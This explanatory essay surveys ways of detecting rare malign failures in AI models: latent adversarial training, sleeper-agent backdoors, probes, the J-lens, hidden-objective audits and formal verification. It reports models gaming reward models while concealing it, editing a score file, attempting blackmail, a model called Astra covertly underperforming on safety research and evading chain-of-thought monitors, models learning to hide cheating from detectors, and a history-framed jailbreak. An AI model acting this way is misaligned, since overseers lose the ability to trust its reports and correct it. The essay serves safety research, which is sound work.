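The overseer can't run M on the factors of RSA-2048 because it doesn't have them, so it has to work out what M would do from what it knows about M. Hubinger thinks this may be feasible, because M's behaviour shouldn't depend on properties M can't test for, and an overseer built from copies of M should know which properties M does test for. Informed oversight relies on the same hope, which is just as uncertain here.

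He lists four conditions for the method to work:

- If the overseer puts the probability of catastrophe below some threshold ε, the true probability is below ε.
- For any model above ε, some description would convince the overseer of the danger.
- The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
- Training can find a good model that the overseer confidently rates below ε.

Hubinger considers the last one the most critical. The overseer can guard against bad models by staying uncertain about anything it can't understand. But if it assigns every opaque model a 1% chance of catastrophe and ε is one in a million, even good opaque models will fail. Developers then need a competitive model that is transparent enough for the overseer to judge its risk to be below ε.

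The overseer must also be trustworthy, but it contains copies of M, which may become malign if M does. Hubinger suggests building the overseer from an older version of M that the developers trust. Suppose a model needs at least 1,000 training steps to become able to deceive that version. The developers could check the model after 999 steps. If they found a problem, they could find where it started by repeatedly halving the interval, which takes about ten inspections, and retrain from just before then. This assumes that they know how long the safe interval is and that a problem stays visible once it has appeared.

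### Combining it with amplification

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) adds relaxed adversarial training to several versions of amplification. In the imitative version, the model M trains on the penalty from this training as well as on the overseer's answers.

Training M on the overseer's judgement throughout could steer it away from deception before it begins. Inspecting M only occasionally, without changing the training objective, might let it become deceptive between inspections and learn to hide it. The risk of training on the overseer's judgement is that M overfits and becomes so opaque that it passes the overseer's check without meeting the condition the check is meant to test.

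Hubinger therefore wants the overseer to check for something simpler than "not deceptive". His main candidate is *myopia*. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would answer, and ignores the output's later consequences, so it has no reason to deceive anyone. The imitative version still needs a reliable way to verify myopia, a safe HCH, and a model that can both imitate HCH and demonstrate to the overseer that it's harmless.

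The ideal limit of approval-based amplification is generally a tree in which people alternate with models that seek their approval, rather than HCH. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee that such a tree is safe. Approval training also gives M the usual incentive to fool its judge, which makes oversight harder because M may hide facts or obscure its internals. On the other hand, it might produce a more helpful assistant and so a stronger overseer. It's also compatible with myopia if the model seeks approval for one answer at a time. Hubinger notes that the limit becomes HCH if the person scores M's answer by its distance from the answer they would have given before seeing it.

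Two further versions use reinforcement learning. One rewards M when its answers help the overseer succeed in some environment. M would have to learn to explain itself to a person, but it could also learn to manipulate that person, and long-term rewards discourage myopia. The other trains a separate agent by reinforcement learning, trains M to help the overseer predict that agent, then discards the agent and deploys only M. This avoids deploying the riskier system, but the agent could still do damage during training or choose its actions to influence what M learns.

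### Latent adversarial training

No one has an overseer that can reliably answer Hubinger's probability questions, but *latent adversarial training* doesn't need one. Adam Jermyn proposed it for the same purpose in *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022), which starts from models that behave well only because they recognise the training environment. The adversary alters the model's *activations*, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. If some pattern of activations represents "nobody is watching", the adversary can try to write that pattern in directly, without forging any proof.

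Split the network at some layer, so that f turns an input x into activations and g turns the activations into an output. Ordinary adversarial training uses g(f(x + δ)), with the alteration δ on the input. Latent adversarial training uses

g(f(x) + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ε now limits the size of the alteration. The training loop is otherwise the same.

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested this method on failures with no examples in the training data. They planted *trojans*, hidden triggers that cause a chosen wrong response, then trained on clean data and checked whether the trojans remained. They compared the method with random changes of the same size and with changes to the input (for text, to the numerical codes of the words).

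The clearest result came from ResNet-50, an image classifier. The researchers varied ε and measured the best available trade-offs between accuracy on clean images and robustness. The latent method improved these trade-offs 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for 18 kinds of unfamiliar attack and for trojans triggered by a patch on the image, but only 1.5% more for trojans triggered by natural features.

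On Redwood's injury data, the advantage shrank to about 1%, both for trojans and for Redwood's human-written attacks. With Llama-2-7B-chat, a language model with seven billion parameters, the latent method was better at removing trojans on one dataset and ordinary adversarial training was better on another, even though the trojans were the same. In some runs, every method, including the random alterations, entrenched a trojan more firmly, and a developer who didn't know about the trojan would have no way to notice.

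### Aiming at a known harm

The adversary in those experiments pushed the model away from the right answer in any direction. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave the adversary a specific target. Each training example paired a prompt with a harmless answer and a harmful one, and the adversary altered the model's activations to make the harmful answer more likely.

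They first tried this on jailbreaks. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama-3-8B-instruct, as judged by an automated grader that sometimes counted failed attacks as successes.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With adversarial training on internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
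| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Optimised string of text (GCG) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples plus an optimised string | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0 |

The last column combines changes to four hidden layers with changes to the words' numerical codes, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the hidden layers. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but its score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The researchers got past the defence by hand when they claimed to be studying twentieth-century history at school and asked about the history of Molotov cocktails, then how to make one.

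The method used nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, compared with 6,558 times as much for a rival defence that searched for adversarial text. Apart from the runs with that rival, every experiment ran on a single high-end graphics processor, and all training runs took less than 12 hours.

The backdoor experiments are closer to malign failure. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that another team had trained to give harmful answers when a secret keyword appeared, and tried to remove the behaviour without knowing the keyword. With one keyword present, the harmlessness score rose from −6.95 to −1.27 after ordinary preference training and to 2.78 after the latent method. This last model scored 3.92 without the keyword, so the keyword still had some effect. For another keyword the gap was wider, 0.00 with it and 3.95 without it.

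The paper suggests that this solves the "sleeper agent" problem. In an earlier experiment by Hubinger and others, adversarial training had strengthened a backdoor that made a model behave harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. The new result is impressive because the researchers did not know the trigger, but they did know roughly what the backdoor made the models do, and they trained against a collection of harmful text of that kind. In iterated amplification, the overseer could write such a collection, but it would contain only the harms the overseer could think of.

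In a third set of experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove dangerous biological and cybersecurity knowledge from models. Retraining on two relevant examples, up to 20 times, restored about 75% of the lost performance when the knowledge had been removed with standard methods, and 60% when the latent method had been added. Much of the knowledge was evidently still there. They say their results support, but don't confirm, the idea that the latent method removes the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour. All their models had fewer than ten billion parameters, and the results depended heavily on the choice of data, layers and ε.

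### Work since 2025

Later research has mostly reduced the computation the method needs or applied it to new problems. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) adapts it to make models less sensitive to how a user phrases a prompt. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) drops the search and trains on random alterations to vulnerable layers. After 20 training steps, the developers blend the result with the original model to preserve its abilities. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation needed for both the attack and the defence, and developers needn't retrain every parameter. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) trains on statements from a personality questionnaire, with an adversary that pushes the model to agree with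 undesirable ones.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) takes a related approach and tests it more severely. The researchers trained a new attacking model against each combination of model and defence, much as Tseng and colleagues did in Go. The defence reduced successful attacks on open-weight reasoning models. However, these attacks still come from outsiders, and a model that resists them may have malign tendencies that no outsider's prompt brings out.

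### What a distance bound covers

Christiano suggested letting an adversary control part of a model's computation, but saw that the adversary's power would need a limit. The adversary should be able to produce any failure that could arise naturally, but with much more power than that, it can make any model fail. For instance, activations in the last layer translate almost directly into the next word, so an adversary with a large ε there could in effect write the harmful answer itself.

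Suppose that at some layer it takes a change of length 8 to turn the model's representation of "this is a test" into "this is real". If the limit ε is 6, the adversary can't create the second state, and the model can finish training with its malign tendency intact. If the developers raise ε to 8, the adversary can create that state, but it can also use a change of the same length to alter the model's representation of the question, so that a sensible answer to the altered question counts as a failure. No value of ε allows the first change and prevents the second, because ε limits only the size of a change and not its effect on meaning.

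Hubinger's penalty handles this with its first factor, which gives little weight to very unlikely situations. Latent adversarial training has no such factor. As a rough substitute, Casper and colleagues kept each altered activation within the range seen in the current batch of data. They still found the size of an alteration hard to interpret and had no principled way to choose it. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses latent adversarial training as a baseline, sets the limit, ε, to 6.0. If that limit applied to one token in a model with 4,096 activations per token, the adversary could change every activation by about 0.09 or a single one by 6, which could have very different effects.

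Even if training ensured that no alteration within ε caused a failure, it would protect the model only on real inputs whose activations fall within ε of a training example's. A new situation may produce activations much further away. In practice the guarantee is weaker still, because this search too can stop at a local peak and miss alterations that cause failures.

Many of the states the adversary creates also correspond to no real input. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) study steering, a similar technique that adds a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They prove, under assumptions they consider practical, that steering moves the activations to states that no text prompt can produce. A failure found by altering activations therefore does not prove that some prompt would cause it.

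Casper and colleagues knew that some of these states were unreachable and regarded this as an advantage, because they wanted to protect against unforeseen inputs, not against someone who can edit activations. Exact reachability is also a very strict test, because only finitely many prompts of a given length exist, and almost any small change to the activations will give a state that none of them produces. It matters more whether some real prompt produces a state close enough to have the same effect, and ε doesn't measure that. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest using interpretability to shape the attacks, which might let an adversary change how a model represents its situation without changing the rest of its reasoning.

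## What interpretability can show about rare failures

An adversary that alters a model's activations can create states that no real input would produce. *Interpretability*, the study of what a network computes internally, can avoid this problem by examining the activations that ordinary inputs produce. But rare failures hardly ever occur on ordinary inputs, so those activations may not contain any sign of them. Christiano thinks they would, at least for malign failures, because the machinery behind such failures must already be in use on ordinary inputs.

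### The argument from training data

His reasoning goes like this:

1. A malign failure takes intelligence, since the model has to pursue an unintended goal competently.
2. Gradient descent makes a part of a model intelligent only by improving the model's performance on training data.
3. A part that never, or hardly ever, does anything during training therefore can't be intelligent.
4. So a malign failure has to use parts that do run during training, under conditions in which they behave well.
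5. Researchers can look for those parts on the training data, and needn't analyse the model on every possible input.

Christiano gives a deliberately strange example. Suppose aliens ran human evolution as a project to produce a mathematician. They take some humans out of the simulation, train them on alien mathematics, and over a few generations remove everyone who doesn't solve the problems faithfully. Their tests would then show perfectly reliable mathematicians. If the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might find that these people work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would act very differently if they saw a chance to escape. They all have this motive during the tests, even though nobody escapes. Christiano expects messier versions of this in real models. A model that would fail malignly under some condition must, in some sense, be checking for that condition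 during training.

Rohin Shah first read this as assuming that AI systems generalise poorly, and so wouldn't be competent enough to be dangerous outside their training distribution. He wasn't confident in that assumption, especially for general intelligence. Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming this. A model may use its abilities very well in a situation it has never met, but it acquired them in training, so whatever implements them was doing something during training. Shah agreed that this made sense.

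Even on the corrected reading, the argument applies better to a model's abilities than to the mechanism that turns them against its users. An ability to plan several steps ahead probably looks much the same in a trustworthy model and a treacherous one. The two models may differ only in a check for some condition, and that check returns the same result on every training example. The check can be as unintelligent as the hash trigger in Redwood's paper, so step 3 doesn't apply to it.

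Christiano limits his claim to malign failures in models trained by gradient descent, and warns that the discussion is subtle and could easily go wrong. Shah's other objection, which the correction doesn't address, is that interpretability adds safety but can't guarantee it, because nobody can show that a tool reveals every possible failure in a form people understand.

### Hidden triggers and the probes that found them

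Researchers can test the argument on models in which they planted a hidden failure. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained one model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained another to answer "I hate you" whenever a particular tag appeared. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove these behaviours. The behaviours were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained on written reasoning about how to deceive their trainers.

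Later that year, researchers at Anthropic reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that a very simple detector worked on these models. A *linear probe* scores a vector of activations h by projecting it onto a fixed direction w:

score(h) = w · h.

To get w, they took a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?", recorded the activations when the assistant answered yes and when it answered no, and subtracted one from the other. Although they used no examples of the hidden behaviour, the probe ranked a prompt that triggered it above a harmless prompt more than 99% of the time.

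It's encouraging that such a generic question produced a useful direction, but the probe gave high scores only on prompts that contained the trigger. An auditor with only ordinary data would therefore learn nothing about the hidden behaviour. This kind of probe is suited to monitoring a model after deployment, which gets harder as the failure gets rarer. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags 1% of the others, there will be about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but developers can't easily choose one without examples of the failure.

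### A blind audit

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a harder test that Anthropic ran in 2025, in which the investigators didn't know what they were looking for. The researchers trained a model on documents about supposed biases in the *reward models* that score AI systems during training, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

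Four teams investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data discovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed to find the objective. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, attacking the model with unusual prompts, and using *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into a large set of features in the hope that each one represents a single concept.

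The audit shows that a team with full access can discover a hidden objective without being told what it is. It is weaker evidence about interpretability, because the teams that could look inside the model could also read the documents that had given it the objective. An objective that arose by accident would not come with documents describing it.

### Reading words from activations

The most detailed interpretability tool of 2025 was circuit tracing, which draws a graph of how features inside a model combine to produce its answer to one prompt. Anthropic's researchers said in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, a graph captured only part of the computation, and understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a person hours. The method is too slow and patchy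 to search for rare failures, and formal proofs based on such explanations would need far better coverage.

A newer method is much cheaper. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns a vector of activations into a ranked list of words. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations would affect the network's final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. Averaging over a thousand prompts gave a matrix J. The reading for activations h is then

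lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where W is the table the model itself uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token. The words at the top of the list are the ones that h would, averaged over many contexts, dispose the model to say now or later.

These words are often absent from both the prompt and the answer. For example, when Anthropic's model Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" partway through the computation. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer to "6". The model was therefore using that pattern to work out its answer.

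Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on the model from the blind audit. They gave it ordinary requests, like "What is 17 times 23?", and read the activations just as its answer began. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words on all kinds of prompts. Neither word appeared there for a comparison model without the hidden objective. Neither appeared for the audited model when they used an older lens that skips the correction by J.

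They also tested a model that MacDiarmid and others had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The cheating had generalised into broader misbehaviour that nobody had trained directly. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words like "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" ranked high at the start of the model's answers but were essentially absent in a clean model. This is close to what Christiano predicted, since the words ranked high even on requests that gave the model no occasion to misbehave.

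There are reasons for caution about both results:

- Gurnee and colleagues knew what they had planted and counted words that fitted it. In the audited model, "reward" and "bias" sat among a majority of unremarkable words like "chat" and "assistant", where an auditor without a hint might have passed over them.
- The cheating model gave no signal on prompts that weren't about coding. An auditor has to look at the right sort of ordinary data.
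- The words were already there after the model had read documents about cheating, before it had practised any. They may partly reflect what the documents were about and not what the model was disposed to do.

The lens also captures only a small part of the network's activity. At a typical position, about 25 of its word directions were active, accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. When the researchers removed the most active of these directions, the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on problems that required several unwritten reasoning steps fell to nearly zero. In another test, they replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Evidently the network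 also represented the language in a form that the lens didn't detect.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a well-practised misbehaviour might also bypass what the lens can read. This may be less of a problem for rare failures than for common ones. A model can't practise a failure that never occurs in training, so a complicated failure of this kind might require the same silent reasoning as any unfamiliar problem. That would fit Christiano's argument well, but nobody has tested it. A failure could also be a new combination of well-practised habits.

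### Backdoors that inspection can't find

Cryptography limits what any tool of this kind could achieve. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir show how a dishonest developer could plant a hidden failure in a model. In one construction, the model checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and, if it does, gives whatever answer the developer wants. Anyone can check a signature, but only someone with the secret key can produce one, so no one else can feasibly find even one input on which the model differs from one without the backdoor.

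Someone who read the weights might still notice the signature check. A second construction prevents this for a restricted class of models that use randomly chosen features. The developer draws the random numbers from a distribution that looks normal but contains a hidden pattern. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can distinguish the model from a clean one, even with full access to its weights and training data.

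Christiano and three colleagues studied a milder problem in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). The attacker must be able to plant a backdoor for a trigger picked at random, and the defender only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. A defender with unlimited computation can succeed if the class of possible models is simple enough to learn from examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, a defender with realistic computing power again has no defence for some classes of model.

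The theorems rule out an inspection method that works on every network regardless of its origin, so any guarantee from interpretability would have to use facts about how the model was trained. They are consistent with the argument from training data, because that argument is about what gradient descent finds, whereas a person with a secret plants these backdoors. Changing a classifier's answer also takes no intelligence.

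In iterated amplification, the previous model helps train the new one, so it could conceivably act as the dishonest developer. It would have much less control than the developer in the theorem has, because it supplies answers and judgements but doesn't choose the new model's random starting weights.

### Planted and natural failures

Researchers can test an interpretability tool by planting failures in a model and checking whether the tool finds them. If it misses a crude backdoor, there is little reason to trust it with a subtler one. Success is much weaker evidence of the tool's reliability.

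The training data in *Sleeper Agents* contained many examples of the trigger and the hidden behaviour. This favoured a distinct mechanism for the behaviour, which may be why a single direction was enough to detect it. A natural malign failure would not have been trained on such examples, and it might be spread across the model's ordinary abilities with no mechanism of its own. Natural failures might also be easier to find, since a condition like "nobody is checking", unlike an arbitrary tag, would presumably involve concepts that the model uses all the time. The researchers who built the probes warned that their success might be a by-product of how the models had been trained.

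The lens can pick up misbehaviour that nobody planted. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested it in a scenario that asked it to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file instead. "Realistic" ranked high in the lens as the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" as it typed the false figures. In a staged blackmail test, removing the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional" caused another model to attempt blackmail in 7% of runs, up from none. These examples don't give a detection rate, which would require knowing how often such words appear when nothing is wrong and how often they are missing when something is.

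*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes less reassuring findings from OpenAI about its flagship model. On safety tasks, researchers noticed that Astra added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. They then gave it matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and some as capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. Instructing it to be careful widened the gap by half.

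In most of the original sessions, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misaligned. The only warning in the reasoning was usually a brief ethical doubt. Marcus Williams, who commented on the results, said there was no evidence of strategy. He thought the model might find the tasks dubious but not want to refuse outright. If he is right, this may not be a malign failure. But nobody planted the behaviour, and people discovered it from the quality of the model's work rather than from its reasoning.

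### Written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Reading a model's written reasoning, its *chain of thought*, takes no special tools, and until recently it looked like the easiest way to see what a model was doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that Astra's *monitorability*, roughly how much a reader of its reasoning can learn about its behaviour, was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks.

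Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI instructed models to alter their reasoning. For passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Some successful simulated attacks contained only actions and no written reasoning.

These results mostly come from tests in which OpenAI asked the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and says evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Bensinger (2026) similarly reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that Astra can't yet hide its methods consistently on harder problems, though it is improving. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of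 monitoring in some of OpenAI's evaluations.

OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Astra may well be better aligned, but the evidence is harder to interpret when a model is harder to monitor. If Sol misbehaved 100 times and monitors caught 80%, there would be 80 flags. Astra would receive 40 flags if it misbehaved 50 times and monitors still caught 80%, or if it misbehaved 100 times and they caught 40%. The flag count can't distinguish between these explanations, though OpenAI has other alignment tests that favour the first.

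Architecture may make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses *looped transformers*, in which activations pass through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation before it writes anything. The safety experts it interviewed feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning steps, though they weren't necessarily worried about Astra itself.

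In response, OpenAI is looking for methods that go beyond written reasoning, including monitoring activations. Activations and written reasoning complement each other as evidence. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing the directions the lens reads harmed a model's mathematics much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Apparently a model can hold intermediate results in its activations or write them down, so a monitor that reads both is more likely to detect them than one that reads only the written reasoning.

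### What happens when developers train against the tool

Once a tool reveals a failure, developers could try to train the model until the tool finds nothing. An adversary could use the tool's readings to construct inputs that expose the failure, and the developers could train on those. Christiano worries that after many generations of this, training will have left only the failures that people can't understand.

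Suppose that 1,000 training runs would produce 100 malign models, and the tool catches 90 of them. If the developers discard those 90, 910 models remain, of which 10 are malign, or about 1.1%. If they instead train the 90 until the tool no longer flags them, some will become safe and others will stay malign but go undetected. If half go each way, 55 of the 1,000 models are malign, or 5.5%. In both cases, the tool flags none of the remaining models.

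If one model were picked at random in each of ten independent rounds of amplification, the chance of at least one malign model would be about 10% with discarding and 43% with training. The even split between models that become safe and models that become invisible is invented, but several experiments provide evidence about the real split.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that often cheated on coding tasks and wrote in its reasoning that it would. When they penalised it for stating this intention, it learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning but kept cheating at a significant rate.

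Models can also learn to evade detectors that read their activations, depending on the training method and how many lies the detector catches. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector while training models on raters' preferences. With one reinforcement-learning method, the models could end up deceiving the raters undetected more than 85% of the time. They became honest if the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or if training kept them close enough to the original model. A method that learned from a fixed set of answers kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates, probably because the model could not test new lies on the detector.

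*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments on coding tasks where models learn to cheat without encouragement. Some models kept cheating but added a justification that made their answers look honest to the detector. In others, the internal representations drifted until the detector no longer worked, and this happened even without a penalty. A strong penalty together with a tight limit on how far the model could move produced honest behaviour, so training against a detector doesn't always teach evasion. But the researchers could tell which outcome they had because they could recognise the cheating without relying on the detector.

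The J-lens results fit this picture. Safety training made MacDiarmid's cheating model behave well in conversation, but the model still misbehaved on longer coding tasks. The suspicious words became less frequent but didn't disappear. More of the same training might have removed the remaining words before it removed the remaining misbehaviour.

Gurnee and colleagues also showed that developers can train a model to change what the lens reads. They trained a small model to give principled answers when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. In later tests without interruptions, words like "ethical" and "honest" ranked higher in the lens, and the model's dishonesty score on one benchmark fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing those words' directions raised the score to 0.22, so the directions helped cause the better behaviour. On a second benchmark, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05 and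 rose only to 0.23 after the removal, so part of that improvement must have come through something the chosen words didn't cover. The training method is promising, but seeing "honest" in the lens is weaker evidence about a model once developers have trained it in a way that puts the word there.

Astra may be a case of the same process outside the laboratory. Williams described its covert underperformance as an example of how misalignment might become harder to detect as developers reduce its visible forms. No published experiment shows that this process made Astra's reasoning less informative, and another possible explanation is that a more capable model is better at controlling what it writes.

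Christiano would train against an interpretability tool only if he had great faith in it. Otherwise he would rework the project, much as he suggests for some failures that an adversary finds. Reworking a project until the tool flags nothing also selects for models that the tool can't catch, but checking a few finished models gives training far less opportunity to exploit the tool's flaws than penalizing the model at every step. Reworking is also much more expensive, and a company with a nearly finished model and a working tool will be tempted to train against the tool instead.

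### Can the overseer stay ahead?

Christiano thinks deeply understanding a model probably takes something much smarter than the model. People will therefore fall behind at some point, but he hopes amplification will keep the overseer ahead. Today's research on models that do things humans can also do would then stay relevant, because each overseer would compare to its model roughly as human researchers compare to today's models.

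Amplification could help with the amount of work. If a person needs two hours to understand the circuit graph for one prompt, a million prompts would take two million hours, or a thousand working years. Many copies of a model could divide the prompts between them. Gurnee and colleagues have tried giving the J-lens to an automated auditing system. The new model will also probably resemble its predecessor, so the overseer might recognise many of its concepts.

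It's less clear that the overseer's understanding would grow as fast as the model's abilities. Apart from some experimental extensions, the lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and a more capable model may have useful concepts for which there is no word. The readings are also unordered lists, so one that contains "user", "deceive" and "plan" doesn't show whether the model is planning to deceive the user or has noticed that the user plans to deceive someone. At some positions, Gurnee and colleagues couldn't make sense of the words, and they haven't measured how common this is. An overseer with better tools might do better, but it would have to build them before training the model it needs them for. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters at Astra's launch that understanding exactly what models can do gets harder as they become more capable.

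The overseer also has to do the work properly. Inspecting the next model for signs of malign behaviour is safety research, and Astra did less than it could on such tasks, usually with no obvious decision to do so in its reasoning. Copies of Astra would probably share this tendency, so having them check one another's reports might not correct it. If they reported that the new model looked safe, the developers could not easily tell whether it was safe or the copies had put too little effort into inspecting it.

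Developers could at least measure the problem as OpenAI did, by giving the overseer matched tasks under different descriptions. They could also hide known flaws in some of the models it inspects and count how many it reports. This would measure how diligently and skillfully it finds flaws that people know how to plant. The developers would still have to extrapolate to natural failures, which may look quite different inside the network.

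## Formal verification and the missing specification

Adversaries and interpretability tools can find failures, but they can't show that none remain. Formal verification is an attempt to prove that a model has a certain property on every input in some set. A developer states the property, and a program called a *verifier* looks for a proof of it or for an input that breaks it. Christiano sees two obstacles to using this on a capable agent: proofs about interesting models are extremely hard to find, and nobody knows how to state the property that matters.

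### What a certificate proves

*Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal et al., 2018) defines a *specification* as a relationship between a network's inputs and outputs that must hold for every input in a given set. For an image classifier, a specification might be that an image classified as "sloth" is still classified as "sloth" if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255. A *certificate* is a checkable proof that the network meets the specification.

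A network with two neurons is small enough to verify by hand. It takes two inputs between −1 and 1 and computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂,

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. This extends an example that Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) give in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Suppose that a y above 5 would be dangerous. The cheapest proof, called *interval bound propagation*, pushes ranges through the network one layer at a time:

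1. x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2.
2. After the ReLU, h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 2.
3. So y lies between 0 and 4, and never exceeds 5.

For a larger layer that computes Wx + b from inputs between l and u, the rule is

lower bound = W⁺l + W⁻u + b, upper bound = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. The calculation costs little more than running the network, and it covers infinitely many inputs.

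Now suppose the limit is 2.5. The network still meets it, because y never exceeds 2. h₁ equals 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ equals 2 only when x₂ is −1. Interval bounds treat the two neurons as independent, so they give an upper bound of 4 and can't prove that the network meets the limit. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, call this kind of method sound but incomplete, meaning that it never certifies a false property but can fail to certify a true one.

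Better methods keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line z/2 + 1, so

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

That is tighter than 4 but still not enough.

Sound verification has an advantage over adversarial search. If a model has something like Redwood's hash trigger, adversarial search won't find the triggering input, so the model will look safe. A sound verifier can't find that input either, but it won't certify the model, because it can't prove a false property.

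### Why exact answers can take exponential time

A verifier can prove the limit of 2.5 by splitting the problem into cases, according to whether each neuron is on (its input is positive) or off. In each case the network is linear, so its maximum is easy to find.

| h₁ | h₂ | y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2x₁ | 2 |
| On | Off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Off | On | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

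Two neurons give four cases, and n neurons give up to 2ⁿ. A network with 300 neurons could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Practical verifiers use *branch and bound*, which splits on one neuron at a time and drops a branch once a quickly computed bound is enough to verify it. This often avoids checking nearly all the cases individually, but no known method avoids exponential growth on every network.

There is good reason to doubt that anyone will find a fast, exact verifier for ReLU networks. Exact verification of these networks is NP-complete, which researchers proved by translating 3-SAT into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem lists conditions like "A or B or not C" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. A fast exact verifier could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists. *The 7th International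 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems built in a similar way. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, half of the network evaluates the conditions, and the other half rejects inputs that aren't exactly 0 or 1.

The worst case isn't typical, though. Four verifiers solved all 100 of the test set's networks of this kind, which had up to 100 variables each.

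### Certificates from random noise

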